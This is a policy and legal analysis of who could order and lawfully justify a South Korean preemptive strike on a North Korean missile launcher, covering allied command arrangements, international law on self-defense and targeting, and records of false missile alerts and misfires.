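Before a war begins, a South Korean commander would face that choice. South Korea has directed its own forces in peacetime since 1994, and a US general takes over the assigned units only in war. So South Korea could order its own strike on a launcher preparing to fire the first missile, but much of the intelligence about that launcher would probably come from the United States.

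### Two chains of command

Operational control (OPCON) is the authority to direct forces in operations. It doesn't cover discipline, supply or unit training, which each country manages for its own forces. In peacetime, the chairman of South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff has OPCON over South Korean troops.

In war, control of assigned allied forces would pass to Combined Forces Command (CFC), the alliance's joint headquarters. A US four-star general commands CFC, with a South Korean four-star general as deputy. The US general also commands US Forces Korea and the United Nations Command, which maintains the 1953 armistice. Clint Work explains in *No More Delays* (2022) that CFC controls only the units on an agreed list, which the two countries can change at any time.

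CFC's commander answers to both governments. The two countries' top officers direct the commander through the Military Committee. It operates under the Security Consultative Meeting, an annual meeting of the two defense ministers, who answer to the presidents. Cha (2025) notes in *OPCON Transition* that the alliance has no standing political council like NATO's. With only minutes to decide, the presidents would have to reach each other directly or rely on what they had already agreed.

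### From peacetime to wartime control

The allies in Korea rank their readiness by DEFCON, or defense readiness condition, with lower numbers for greater danger. South Korean press accounts usually describe the levels like this:

| Level | Situation | Who directs the listed South Korean units |
|---|---|---|
| DEFCON 4 | Normal since the armistice | South Korea's Joint Chiefs |
| DEFCON 3 | Serious tension | CFC, once both governments approve |
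| DEFCON 2 | Troops receive ammunition and units fill their ranks | CFC |
| DEFCON 1 | War is imminent or under way | CFC |

Nam and Cha (2025), in *안보환경 변화와 전시작전통제권 전환에 대한 새로운 접근 필요성* ("The Need for a New Approach to OPCON Transfer in a Changed Security Environment"), write instead that CFC's commander gains control only after both governments agree that wartime has begun and declare it. Even a North Korean attack would not transfer control without that declaration. On either account, both governments must consent, and they could hardly complete the handover in the 16 minutes that a solid-fuel launcher might be exposed.

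The US general holds some powers in peacetime. When South Korea took back peacetime control of its forces in 1994, the allies left six areas under CFC, an arrangement called Combined Delegated Authority. Park Jeong-hyeon (2022) lists them in a master's thesis on allied exercises: deterrence and crisis management, war planning, doctrine, joint exercises, shared intelligence, and making the two countries' command systems work together. The US general can therefore plan and rehearse a strike on launchers and manage the intelligence that might prompt it, while a South Korean officer commands the missiles.

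According to an undated CFC staff document that Work cites, South Korea's Joint Chiefs received the title of operational control for political reasons, and CFC received the delegated powers so it could do its job. South Korea and the United States now interpret those powers differently, and this disagreement is most likely to cause trouble in a crisis.

The allies' war plans cover striking first. Yang Nak-gyu reports in *South Korea-U.S. Combined Drills See Evolving "OPLAN"* that their 2015 plan, OPLAN 5015, included units for preemptive strikes and for killing the North's leaders. Hackers, probably North Korean, stole it in 2016. Its successor, OPLAN 2022, deals with the period before a nuclear attack, when the allies would look for signs of one and try to prevent it by every means, including diplomacy. Published accounts don't specify who would order a strike under this plan before wartime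 control passed to CFC.

### One launcher, two routes to an order

If a South Korean drone spotted a launcher near Wonsan raising its missile while the alert level was still DEFCON 4, the request to strike it would probably start at Strategic Command. South Korea created the command in October 2024 to run the Kill Chain, missile defense and retaliation plans. Before then, War on the Rocks wrote that a three-star officer would command strategic weapons that the army, navy and air force had managed separately. The command comes under the Joint Chiefs, and the country's top leader would decide whether to fire.

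South Korean law puts the defense minister between the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the president. If the chairman, the minister and the president each needed a separate one-minute briefing, the president would have one minute left of the four in the earlier example. If all three joined the same call, the president would have three minutes left. That would save two minutes, as much as software would save by detecting and identifying the launcher instantly.

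The constitution also requires the cabinet to deliberate on important military matters, and the prime minister and the responsible ministers to countersign the president's acts. Nobody could complete these steps in four minutes. The requirements matter in practice, because the Constitutional Court cited similar failures when it removed President Yoon Suk Yeol in April 2025 for declaring martial law. A president would probably have to put a general strike plan before the cabinet in advance, or argue afterward that the emergency excused completing the steps late.

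Acting through the alliance adds a second government to the decision. Under the crisis-management power, CFC's commander could consult the South Korean chairman and recommend a response, but could not order South Korean missiles to fire. American weapons in Korea would need an order from the US president, passed through Indo-Pacific Command in Hawaii. If the launcher appeared at 2 p.m. in Seoul, it would be midnight in Washington, or 1 a.m. in summer.

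### Whether Seoul could act alone

Under the alliance's rules, as far as they are public, Seoul could order a strike on its own. It controls its forces in peacetime, and none of the six delegated powers is described as a veto. It could also keep control of its units by refusing to declare wartime. South Korean officers have taken units out of allied control before, as Park Chung-hee did without American approval in the 1961 coup and military leaders did in 1980 to crush protests in Gwangju. Neither case involved North Korea, but both show that allied control depends on South Korean officers continuing to accept it. Whether international law would permit the strike is a separate question.

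The best legal counterargument is that the power over crisis management implies a duty to consult. The US general could also object that a strike would break the armistice. But Work notes that since 1994 the general has lacked full authority to make South Korean forces comply with it.

In practice, Washington has restrained Seoul through pressure. In November 2010 North Korea shelled the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong, killing four people. Robert Gates, then US defense secretary, recalled in his memoir *Duty* (2014) that Seoul first planned a response with aircraft and artillery that the Americans considered disproportionate. American leaders talked their counterparts out of it in phone calls over several days. Work describes similar pressure in 2015. A launcher that fires in 16 minutes leaves no time for such calls, so Washington would have to influence Seoul beforehand, through plans,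 exercises and standing agreements.

Some South Korean officials wanted to keep Strategic Command independent because they feared that the United States might block a preemptive strike to avoid North Korean nuclear retaliation against American cities, according to War on the Rocks. The two presidents' Washington Declaration of April 2023 instead committed South Korea to connect the new command closely with Combined Forces Command. The declaration doesn't specify whether Seoul must notify the Americans before a strike or get their approval.

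Intelligence is the bigger practical limit on Seoul's ability to strike alone. If an American satellite found the launcher, Washington could prevent a strike by passing the data on late, and its restrictions on intelligence sharing in 2026 show that it is willing to withhold some. Seoul could identify and strike the launcher without American help if a South Korean drone found it. Such cases are probably a minority, because an older estimate put South Korea's dependence on American intelligence about the North at 70 to 90 percent.

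South Korean leaders have also worried that Washington might strike first and draw them into a war. President Roh Moo-hyun's advisers wanted wartime OPCON in the 2000s partly to prevent this. In August 2017, as the Trump administration threatened the North, President Moon Jae-in said that nobody could take military action on the peninsula without South Korea's consent. However, the United States commands its own forces in peacetime, just as South Korea does, and wartime OPCON wouldn't give Seoul authority over American bombers flying from Guam.

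### OPCON transfer as of December 2026

South Korea wants control of its forces in wartime too. Under a plan the allies adopted in 2018, a South Korean general would lead Combined Forces Command (CFC), with an American as deputy. Before the transfer, South Korea must be able to lead the combined defense, the alliance must be able to counter the North's nuclear weapons and missiles, and the region must be stable enough. The allies are testing the future command in three stages.

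*Seoul expects substantive progress on OPCON transfer at early 2027 defense talks* (Bahk, 2026) reports that the allies completed the second-stage assessment during their summer exercise in August. They ended that exercise early after President Trump called for smaller drills. The Korea Times warned at the time, in *Scaled-back drills cast uncertainty over OPCON transfer timeline* (2026), that this would probably limit the chance to judge South Korea's readiness, so the assessment may be weaker evidence than one based on a full exercise.

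The governments still have to verify the result and agree on a target year. Seoul hoped to do both at the annual ministers' meeting, but *Korea-US annual security meeting pushed to early 2027* (Bahk, 2026) reports that the date slipped from October to November, then to December and finally into the new year. President Lee Jae Myung wants the transfer before his term ends in 2030.

General Xavier Brunson, who commands CFC, said in October that North Korea's recent launches meant "conditions have changed" and called for new standards. South Korea's defense ministry replied that the transfer might never happen if the standards kept changing, according to The Korea Herald's *Pentagon reaffirms conditions-based OPCON transition to S. Korea amid debate over timing* (2026). The ministry's complaint is fair, because the condition of regional stability is so vague that either government could use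 it to delay the transfer indefinitely. But the North's arsenal has also grown since the allies wrote the conditions.

The allies have not settled the structure of the future command either. The Korea Times' *Korea, US float 'parallel' combined command structure after OPCON transition* (2026) reported on December 2 that they had begun exchanging views on replacing CFC with two separate national commands, with South Korea's leading and the American one supporting it. US troops would then not have to serve under a foreign general, a prospect that observers consider one reason for Washington's reluctance. No formal talks had begun. The Korea Herald's *S. Korea says post-OPCON transition command setup with US still undecided* (2026) reported that the defense ministry denied on December 7 that the allies had chosen a structure or agreed to dissolve CFC.

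Keeping CFC would not settle who commands US forces. South Korea's Ministry of National Defense wrote in 2018 that the South Korean commander would lead the combined forces, including US reinforcements. In 2026, Ahn Gwang-chan, a retired South Korean general, still asked whether that commander would control US units or only coordinate with them (Bahk (2026), in *Korea's role in combined command set to grow after OPCON transfer*).

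### What each structure would do to decision speed

None of these proposals would change much about ordering a strike on a launcher seen before a war, because Seoul already controls its forces in peacetime. The transfer could still move the crisis-management and planning powers from an American general to a South Korean one. Yang Uk argues in *전작권 전환, 그 이후는 준비돼 있는가* (2026) ("Are We Ready for What Comes After OPCON Transfer?") that South Korea would have to take on intelligence gathering, target selection and control of escalation along with formal command. According to the ministry's *2020 Defence White Paper* (2020), the United States would still provide "bridging and enduring capabilities" after the transfer.

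The number of people who must agree affects both speed and safety. Suppose that each of two decision makers has a 70 percent chance of approving a strike on a real attacker in time, and a 10 percent chance of approving one after a false alarm. If they judge independently, the results are:

| Who decides | Real attacker struck in time | Strike after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One alone | 70% | 10% |
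| Two, and both must agree | 49% | 1% |
| Two, and either may act | 91% | 19% |

Before a war, each government commands its own weapons, so the alliance's rules most resemble a system in which either can order a strike alone. Consultation makes the decision more like one that both must approve. The 1 percent figure is optimistic because both governments would probably rely on the same American data. Errors that misled one government would probably mislead the other, so the second approval would delay the strike without adding much protection.

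Once a war has begun, CFC can work like a single decision maker because both governments agree on the rules in advance and one commander applies them to each launcher. Putting a South Korean general in charge wouldn't add a step, but it could slow some strikes if that general knew less about American forces. Cha doubts that a South Korean commander would have full insight into those forces' plans and operations.

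Two parallel commands would have to pass a target between them whenever one country's sensor found a launcher and the other's weapon was best placed to hit it. If that took two minutes, the commander in the 16-minute example would have two minutes instead of four. If 70 to 90 percent of detections came from American sensors and South Korea fired all the missiles, the average delay would be 1.4 to 1.8 minutes per launcher. Both commands could also fire at the same launcher while another escaped, unless someone divided the targets between them.

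As some remedies, the 2007 plan for parallel commands kept the Military Committee and added a center to coordinate the two commands. It also left combined air operations under American officers, according to Work. If the allies revived that arrangement, an American would direct the fighters hunting launchers while a South Korean directed the ballistic missiles. A shared digital target list could cut the two-minute handover to seconds, but only if each command had already agreed to fire at targets the other identified.

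Critics of the 2007 plan feared that the two commands would work at cross purposes. They pointed to the Korean War, when US forces under two separate American generals suffered one of the worst defeats in US history. Retired General Paul LaCamera, who once commanded US forces in Korea, expects the allies to accept a "suboptimal" structure because they can agree on it, then fix it quickly once fighting starts. In the Korea Times' *Former USFK commanders raise concerns over command structure after OPCON transfer* (2026), he gives the reason as "adapt or perish". The allies may have time to adapt in a long ground war, but North Korea could fire its first salvo before they changed the structure.

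### Japanese strikes and South Korean consent

Japan could soon order strikes on North Korea as well. In December 2022 its government decided to acquire "counterstrike" weapons to hit targets in enemy territory. It has since ordered up to 400 American Tomahawk cruise missiles, which have a range of about 1,600 kilometers, and developed a version of its own Type 12 missile that can fly about 1,000 kilometers.

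South Korea's foreign ministry responded that any such action seriously affecting the peninsula's security would require close consultation and Seoul's prior consent. A Japanese official said Japan would decide for itself and that in an emergency there might be no time to ask. The disagreement is partly about territory. Article 3 of South Korea's constitution, which Park quotes, defines the national territory as the whole peninsula and its islands, so under the constitution a missile landing near Pyongyang would hit South Korean territory. In 2015 Japan's defense minister, Gen Nakatani, told his South Korean counterpart that some people thought Seoul's effective control ended at the armistice line.

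Lack of time is a weak argument against consulting South Korea when Japan is using the weapons it is now buying. Kumamoto, a base for Type 12 missiles in southwestern Japan, is about 820 kilometers from Pyongyang. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometers per hour would take about 55 minutes to cover that distance, and one fired from a ship 500 kilometers away would take 33. Neither would arrive in time to hit a launcher exposed for 16 minutes. The targets would more likely be fixed sites, or places where launchers might return to reload, and a five-minute call to Seoul would delay such a strike only slightly. However, South Korea might still refuse, and Japan is unlikely to give it a veto while missiles are landing on Japanese cities.

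Even if Japan did not ask for South Korea's consent, it would have a practical reason to warn Seoul of a strike. The straight line from Kumamoto to Pyongyang crosses the South Korean coast near Busan and runs most of the length of the country. Without warning, South Korean air defense crews would see unidentified cruise missiles approaching during a war. Japan could send its missiles around the coast, but that would lengthen the flight. Japan and South Korea have not published any agreement on how Tokyo would give notice of a strike or how Seoul would respond.

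## When the law permits striking a launcher first

Both Koreas joined the United Nations in 1991, so the UN Charter governs a strike by either on the other, whichever ally orders it. Article 2(4) forbids member states to threaten or use force against one another. Article 51 preserves a right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". The Security Council can also authorize force, but China or Russia could veto a resolution to do so, which leaves South Korea to rely on Article 51.

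A state that uses force in self-defense must immediately report it to the Security Council, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) stresses that this state bears the burden of justifying the force. The force must be necessary, meaning that peaceful measures would not have stopped the attack, and proportionate, meaning no greater than needed to stop it.

The words "if an armed attack occurs" appear to rule out a preemptive strike, but some governments and lawyers read them more broadly.

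### How early self-defense can begin

On the narrowest reading of the law, a state may use force only once an attack has begun. NK News' *Right to self-defense?* describes this as the view of most countries. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 states, has repeatedly endorsed it, as international law professor Kevin Jon Heller points out in Opinio Juris' *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (2025). North Korea belongs to the movement, but in 2022 Kim Jong Un announced a law that provides for preemptive nuclear strikes.

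Even on this reading, someone has to decide when a missile attack begins. The Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein argued that a state need not wait for the first explosion if the attacker has already set the attack in motion. On this view, the United States could lawfully have sunk the Japanese fleet on its way to Pearl Harbor in 1941. A North Korean crew carrying out an order to fire at Seoul would be in a similar position, but the South would have to know about the order.

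A broader reading also allows force against an imminent attack. The main statement of this rule comes from a dispute over the Caroline, an American steamboat that had carried supplies to rebels in British Canada. In December 1837 militia under a Royal Navy commander crossed into the United States, set the boat on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls, killing two people. Jeremy Wright, in *Attorney General's speech at the International Institute for Strategic Studies*, quotes the standard from the diplomatic letters that followed. The threat had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment of deliberation".

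The last phrase describes how close the danger must be. It does not permit a state to strike without thinking, because someone still has to judge whether the danger is that close. Ashley Deeks, an American law professor, sets a strict standard for that judgment in *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* (2015). The state must be virtually certain that the attack will come, when and where it will happen, and who will carry it out.

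Under the widest reading, the test is whether a state has reached its last chance to act, not how soon the attack would come. Michael Schmitt, an American specialist in military law, proposed this reading more than 20 years ago. The enemy must be able to attack, must have decided to attack, and must be about to move beyond the reach of an effective defense. A 2018 Just Security article co-written by Schmitt applies the test to North Korea and requires an attack that was "almost certainly going to occur".

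Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published a related set of principles in 2012. To decide whether an attack is imminent, a government would consider:

- how serious and immediate the threat is
- how probable the attack is
- whether it belongs to a continuing pattern of armed activity
- how much harm it would do
- whether a later chance to stop it would cost fewer innocent lives

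Under these principles, a government does not need to know where an attack will fall or exactly what form it will take, as long as it has a "reasonable and objective basis" for expecting one. This standard is much lower than the near certainty Deeks describes.

In Wright's 2017 speech, Britain endorsed Bethlehem's factors for responding to attacks by armed groups such as terrorists. Wright also rejected preemptive strikes against more remote threats. A 2016 Obama administration framework, quoted in Duke University's *Assessing the legal case for the use of force against North Korea* (2017), went further by applying the same factors to a first use of force against another state. The American statement therefore supports the Kill Chain more directly than the British one.

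Heller counts at most four states that have invoked the last-chance test: the United States, Britain, Australia and Israel. That is too few to change customary law, which depends on what states generally do and accept as law. Heller also considers the test too easy to stretch. In 2022 Schmitt wrote that an enemy must have the capability to attack, but in 2025 he accepted that Iran's likely acquisition of a nuclear weapon in the near term might be enough. This criticism is fair but matters less in Korea, because North Korea already has the missiles. The condition most in doubt there is whether North Korea has decided to attack.

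### The three readings applied to launchers

| Case | Attack must have begun | Attack must be imminent | Last chance to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A launcher leaves its tunnel | No | No, without other evidence | No, without evidence of a decision to attack |
| A crew fuels a missile on an announced test date | No | No | No |
| Crews raise several missiles during a crisis | No, unless the South knows of an order to fire | Yes, if an attack is very likely within minutes | Yes, if the North has decided to attack |
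| A launcher has fired at the South | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A launcher leaving its tunnel can attack, and it may soon disappear into another tunnel. Two of Schmitt's three conditions could therefore be met nearly every time a launcher comes out. The legal case for striking first would then depend entirely on evidence that the North has decided to attack, such as an intercepted order or preparations for war across the country.

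Fueling on an announced test date could be preparation for the test rather than for an attack. In 2006 William Perry, a former US defense secretary, and Ashton Carter, a future one, proposed destroying a North Korean long-range missile on its pad before a test. The Heritage Foundation's *Save Preemption for Imminent North Korean Attack* cites the proposal and warns that such strikes could start a war. None of the three readings supports Perry and Carter's proposal. Security Council resolutions forbid North Korea to test ballistic missiles, but they punish violations with sanctions and do not authorize other states to bomb the launch site. South Korea could strike if it had evidence that the announcement was hiding an attack, but doubts about the announcement alone would not be enough.

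If crews raise several missiles in a crisis, the imminence reading could permit a strike. An attack 16 minutes away would meet the Caroline standard's requirement of immediacy. It would be harder to show that the missiles are for an attack and not a drill. The law gives no percentage, but suppose that "almost certainly" means 95 percent. In the earlier example, an alarm from the detector multiplied the odds of an attack by 95. Leaders would have to put the chance of an attack at about one in six before the alarm to reach 95 percent after it. If the detector wrongly flagged 20 percent of harmless movements, as it might in a crisis, they would have to be 80 percent sure beforehand.

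If North Korea has fired a missile at a South Korean city, it has begun an armed attack on any reading of the law. South Korea may then strike the launcher to prevent another launch, but not merely to punish the North. This requirement is usually easy to meet because the launcher can reload. The 2018 Just Security article argues that an unarmed test missile that fell into the sea would not be an armed attack, even if it landed in Japanese waters, because the International Court of Justice reserves that term for the gravest uses of force. The United States uses a lower threshold, but few other states do.

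In all of these cases, South Korea might instead be able to intercept the missile in flight, which NK News notes the international community would regard as lawful. If South Korea could rely on its interceptors to stop a single conventional missile, it would struggle to show that striking the launcher first was necessary. It would have a much better argument for striking first if it faced a salvo, or had good reason to think the missile was nuclear, because interceptors can miss.

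The proportionality requirement also limits how much of the Kill Chain South Korea could use. The defense ministry includes command posts and support systems among the Kill Chain's targets. Jeong would limit a preemptive strike to nuclear weapons, their stores and the means of delivering them, and would use the fewest aircraft and missiles needed. A strike this limited would be easier to defend as a response to a particular launch than a broad attack on the North's command system.

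### The argument from the unfinished Korean War

The Korean War ended in 1953 with an armistice and no peace treaty. Some lawyers conclude that South Korea and the United States need no new justification for using force, because the war never legally ended. Gordon Chang, an American lawyer, argued in 2009 that North Korea had repeatedly renounced the armistice and that the United States was therefore free to use force. The Duke article also cites the Pentagon's law of war manual, according to which a legal state of war may continue under an armistice. The article adds that the Security Council never withdrew the resolutions behind the original intervention.

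The older law of war offers some support for striking first. The Hague Regulations of 1907 allow a party to denounce an armistice after a serious violation and, in urgent cases, to resume fighting at once. North Korea has violated the armistice. *Uncertainty on The Korean Peninsula* (Lee, 2020) treats those violations as one reason the law on resorting to force there is unclear.

The replies are more convincing. The armistice's terms keep it in force until both sides replace it, so one side cannot end it by announcement. Dapo Akande, a professor of international law, argues that the UN Charter overrides the older right to resume a war. In DIPublico's *Are the two Koreas Now at War?*, Akande adds that lawyers should presume a country does not intend to create a state of war, and that a North Korean renunciation of the armistice did not use the word. The UN General Assembly also declared in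 1970 that states must not use force to violate armistice lines.

Seunghyun Sally Nam, who reviewed the competing views in 2013, places Korea in a mixed condition between war and peace but concludes that a party to the armistice may use force only in self-defense under Article 51.

The argument from the armistice would also apply to both sides. In 2010 a torpedo sank a South Korean warship, killing 46 sailors, and South Korea blamed the North. The International Criminal Court concluded in a 2014 report that the sinking was not a war crime, partly because the two countries were technically still at war. That conclusion concerned how the attack was carried out. If the state of war also gave each side a right to attack, North Korea could lawfully have sunk the ship, and could strike South Korea's missile bases without warning. South Korea could hardly accept that result, since it condemned the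 sinking as a violation of the Charter.

A peace treaty would still bar the parties from using matters it settled to justify force, according to 38 North's *Peace with Pyongyang* (2018). South Korea would keep its right to defend itself against a new attack.

### How states received earlier claims

In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor. All 15 members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted for *Security Council resolution 487 (1981)*, which strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The American government explained that there was no evidence that Iraq had launched or was planning an attack, and that military capacity alone could not justify force (Just Security, *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, 2026).

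The Osirak strike and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which Jeong cites as good examples of preemptive strikes, are poor precedents for South Korea. The Security Council condemned the Osirak strike, and the United States justified the invasion by citing Iraq's violation of a ceasefire resolution.

States were less united about the strikes on Iran. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear and military sites on June 13, 2025. Its letter to the Security Council described an "imminent threat" but, according to Just Security, did not cite Article 51. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22. In its letter, the US Mission to the United Nations (2025) claimed collective self-defense of Israel and described a threat from a weapon Iran might obtain. Terry Gill, a professor of military law, concluded in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) that the strikes resembled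 preventive war, which aims to stop a threat from developing. Gill saw no sign that Iran was preparing a nuclear attack, and negotiations were still under way. Völkerrechtsblog likewise found no concrete evidence that Iran's leaders were committed to such an attack, which even the last-chance test would require.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) presents the war as the latest stage of a continuing conflict and argues that any judgment of imminence must consider decades of Iranian conduct. In April the US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) again relied on a continuing conflict, which closely resembles the armistice argument. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International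 Law"* (2026) replies that an existing conflict determines which rules apply to the fighting but gives neither side a right to begin a new attack. Russia's existing conflict with Ukraine, for example, did not make its 2022 invasion lawful.

Most international lawyers considered the 2026 strikes on Iran illegal, but many governments did not condemn them. Canada and Australia supported them. Britain, France and Germany first said only that they had not taken part, according to Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026). Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) reports that Spain and Italy rejected the operation's legality and that China and Russia condemned it. Belgium's foreign minister said the operation did not comply with the rules but was justified for global security.

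The article suggests that Iran's massacre of protesters in January had reduced sympathy for its government. If so, other governments were responding more to who was struck than to the evidence of an imminent attack. They might similarly tolerate a South Korean strike on North Korea, especially if they are American allies. But Gill warns that silence or expressions of understanding do not create a new legal right.

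None of these cases involved an attacker hitting a missile minutes before its crew was expected to fire. If South Korea could show that an attack was coming, a Kill Chain strike could respond to a more immediate threat than any of them did, and so have a stronger legal justification.

### Carrying out the attack lawfully

A state with a lawful reason to use force must still follow the rules for conducting each attack. These rules apply equally to both sides, whichever started the fighting. Their main text is the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Both Koreas are parties to it. The United States is not, but it accepts many of the same rules as customary law.

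Once fighting has begun, a missile launcher is a lawful target whether or not its crew is about to fire, but the commander must still establish that the vehicle is a launcher and consider who else the strike would harm.

Article 57 of the protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. A 1980 UN protocol on mines defines feasible precautions as those that are practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. Suppose a drone needs 90 seconds for a second look at a vehicle. If the strike can wait six minutes and still succeed, the second look is feasible and the commander should wait for it, but a commander who must fire within 60 seconds may decide without it. If the only evidence is a blurred picture of what could equally be a fuel truck, the commander has to refuse the strike, however little time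 is left.

The duty also covers planners, who have much more time. If staff had months to map the villages around likely firing positions and didn't, they could not blame a four-minute deadline. A commander who approves a list of 50 targets at once has probably not done everything feasible if other officers were free to check each target separately.

Commanders must, as far as feasible, choose weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians, and they must cancel an attack if they learn that the target is not military. Whether they can cancel it depends partly on the missile. A controller who realized ten minutes into an 18-minute cruise missile flight that the target was a fuel truck might still divert the missile, whereas a ballistic missile would already have landed. But the cruise missile would arrive too late to hit a launcher exposed for only 16 minutes, so the weapon that is easier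 to call off may not be a feasible choice.

Proportionality means something different here than it does in self-defense. The commander has to compare the civilian harm expected from one attack with the "concrete and direct military advantage" expected from it, and must not attack if the harm would be excessive. There is no formula for this comparison. A strike expected to kill 20 villagers might be excessive if it destroyed a launcher carrying one conventional missile for use against an empty airfield, but probably not if it stopped a nuclear missile aimed at Seoul. Because sensors cannot show what kind of warhead a missile carries, the commander would have to estimate how likely it was to be nuclear, rather than assume the worst about every launcher, which would justify almost any number of deaths.

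Article 36 of the protocol requires a state to review the legality of any new weapon, means or method of warfare before using it. This rule clearly covers missiles, but it is less clear whether it covers software that only recommends targets, since a person still gives the order. A review would be sensible anyway, because the software affects which vehicles the military attacks. Reviewers would also need to repeat it after important changes. For example, if operators lowered the score at which the software flags a vehicle, a test at the old setting would be little guide to the risk at the new one.

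### Relying on software and making a mistake

No rule forbids a commander to rely on a software recommendation. Commanders already rely on reports from analysts whom they cannot question in detail. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked in 2003 whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected the civilian harm. If that standard were applied to software, it would matter how the program had performed in similar terrain and weather, whether another source agreed, and whether there was time to check.

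An officer could therefore reasonably rely on a well-tested program to identify a launcher, but not treat the program's score as proof that North Korea was about to attack. An officer who knows that the program confuses launchers with fuel trucks in snow also has less excuse for accepting its answer in those conditions.

A commander who honestly mistakes a civilian truck for a launcher will usually not be convicted of a war crime, because a conviction generally requires intent or knowledge. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of needless destruction in Norway, accepting that the destruction had seemed necessary to him at the time even though it turned out not to be. A commander who ignored an obvious warning or skipped an easy check would have a weaker defense. Even if that failure was not a crime, it could violate the duty to take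 precautions. The state is responsible for what its forces do and may owe compensation for violations, even if the commander is not convicted.

Lawyers disagree more about whether a strike is lawful if the government was wrong to think an attack was coming. Bethlehem's principles call for a reasonable and objective basis, and Wright said that governments must assess threats in good faith and on sound evidence. Both formulas suggest that a reasonable government could be wrong and still have acted lawfully. The International Court of Justice took a stricter approach in 2003, in a case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms. It treated the necessity of self-defense as an objective question and left the attacking state no discretion. On that approach, a sincere belief would not excuse South Korea if North Korea had only been conducting a drill. North Korea would then be the victim of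 an unlawful attack and have its own right of self-defense.

The oil platforms case also shows how hard the proof could be. The United States said that Iran had fired the missile that hit an American-flagged tanker off Kuwait in 1987, but the court found the evidence insufficient to show that Iran was responsible. After a Kill Chain strike, South Korea would have to prove that North Korea had been about to fire a missile that never left the ground. Some of the evidence might be American intelligence that Washington did not want to publish, and the strike could have destroyed the launcher and killed the crew who knew their orders.

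## False alerts, misfires and misdirected strikes on record

South Korea has never carried out a Kill Chain strike, so nobody knows how often one would hit the wrong target. The closest evidence comes from false missile warnings, weapons accidents and a mistaken strike in the war with Iran.

### Missile tracks that vanished over the sea

Japan's J-Alert system warns people through phones, loudspeakers and broadcasters when a missile may land in the country or cross it. On October 4, 2022, it correctly warned northern Japan of a North Korean missile that flew over Aomori prefecture. It also sent the warning to small islands that Tokyo administers, far south of the missile's path.

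A month later, at 7:50 a.m. on November 3, the government used J-Alert to tell people in three prefectures to take shelter from a missile it thought had passed overhead at 7:48. Later that morning the defense ministry said the missile had never crossed Japan. Radar operators had lost track of it over the sea, and the warning relied on a predicted path.

On April 13, 2023, during the first test of the Hwasong-18, J-Alert warned at 7:55 a.m. that a missile would fall in or around Hokkaido at about 8:00. The government withdrew the warning at 8:16, after concluding that nothing would land there. Sensors had again lost track of the missile soon after detecting it.

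Officials defended the Hokkaido warning as the safe choice, and they were probably right, since a needless trip to a basement does little harm compared with the many deaths a missed warning could cause. But in a strike before launch, acting on a false track could start a war. Both lost tracks came before the three-way data link began in December 2023. South Korean radars, which are closer to the launch sites, might now expose such an error sooner, though the link can't restore a track that every radar has lost.

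### False warnings in Hawaii, Tokyo and Seoul

At 8:07 a.m. on January 13, 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency falsely warned the whole state of an incoming ballistic missile. All the missile sensors were working properly. A supervisor had started an unannounced drill by playing a recorded message that contained both the word "exercise" and the phrase "this is not a drill". One officer missed the word "exercise", believed the attack was real, and clicked "yes" on the software's prompt to confirm the alert.

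That prompt was a poor safeguard because the one person who had to answer it was already convinced. The agency did not require a second officer to confirm an alert, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*. The two shift supervisors had also misunderstood each other, so the drill was not adequately supervised.

The military quickly verified that there was no missile, and the agency told the governor at 8:09. The Federal Communications Commission's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* records that the public received no official denial until 8:20, on social media. The governor repeated the denial four minutes later and blamed his delay on a forgotten Twitter password (MPR News, 2018). The correction didn't reach phones and televisions until 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert, partly because the agency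 had no cancellation message ready. Hawaii had told residents to expect 12 to 15 minutes between a warning and impact, so a real missile would have landed at about the time of the first public denial. The agency later required two people to send an alert and prepared a cancellation message.

Three days later the Japanese broadcaster NHK told users of its app that North Korea had probably launched a missile and that they should take cover. It corrected the message within five minutes and apologized on air, according to CSIS's *False “Inbound Missile” Alerts in Hawaii and Japan* (2018). NHK blamed a "switching error" and said it knew of no resulting problems, according to iMediaEthics' *Japanese public broadcaster NHK tweets fake North Korean Missile alert*. NHK corrected its error much faster than Hawaii did, probably because it could withdraw its own message without asking anyone.

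North Korea fired a satellite rocket southward at about 6:29 a.m. on May 31, 2023, but it posed no danger to Seoul. The interior ministry issued an air-raid alert for Baengnyeong and Daecheong, two islands near the rocket's path, and told areas that had not received the alert to sound their own. The ministry meant areas on those islands, but an official in Seoul thought the instruction included the capital. At 6:41 the city told its residents to prepare to evacuate, without saying why or where to go.

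The ministry announced at 7:03 that the city had sent the message in error, and the city lifted its alert at 7:25. Mayor Oh Se-hoon apologized but argued that the official may have overreacted, which was better than doing too little. That is a reasonable defense of the official but a weaker one of the system. A missile fired from 200 kilometers away would reach Seoul in about 200 seconds, so a message sent 12 minutes after the launch would have come far too late in a real attack. The government promised clearer messages.

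### Ninety-nine shots at a passenger jet

At about 4 a.m. on June 17, 2011, two South Korean marines on Gyodong, an island beside the North Korean border, mistook an Asiana Airlines plane for a North Korean military aircraft and fired 99 rifle rounds at it over about ten minutes. The plane was flying from Chengdu, China, with 119 people aboard and was descending toward Incheon airport.

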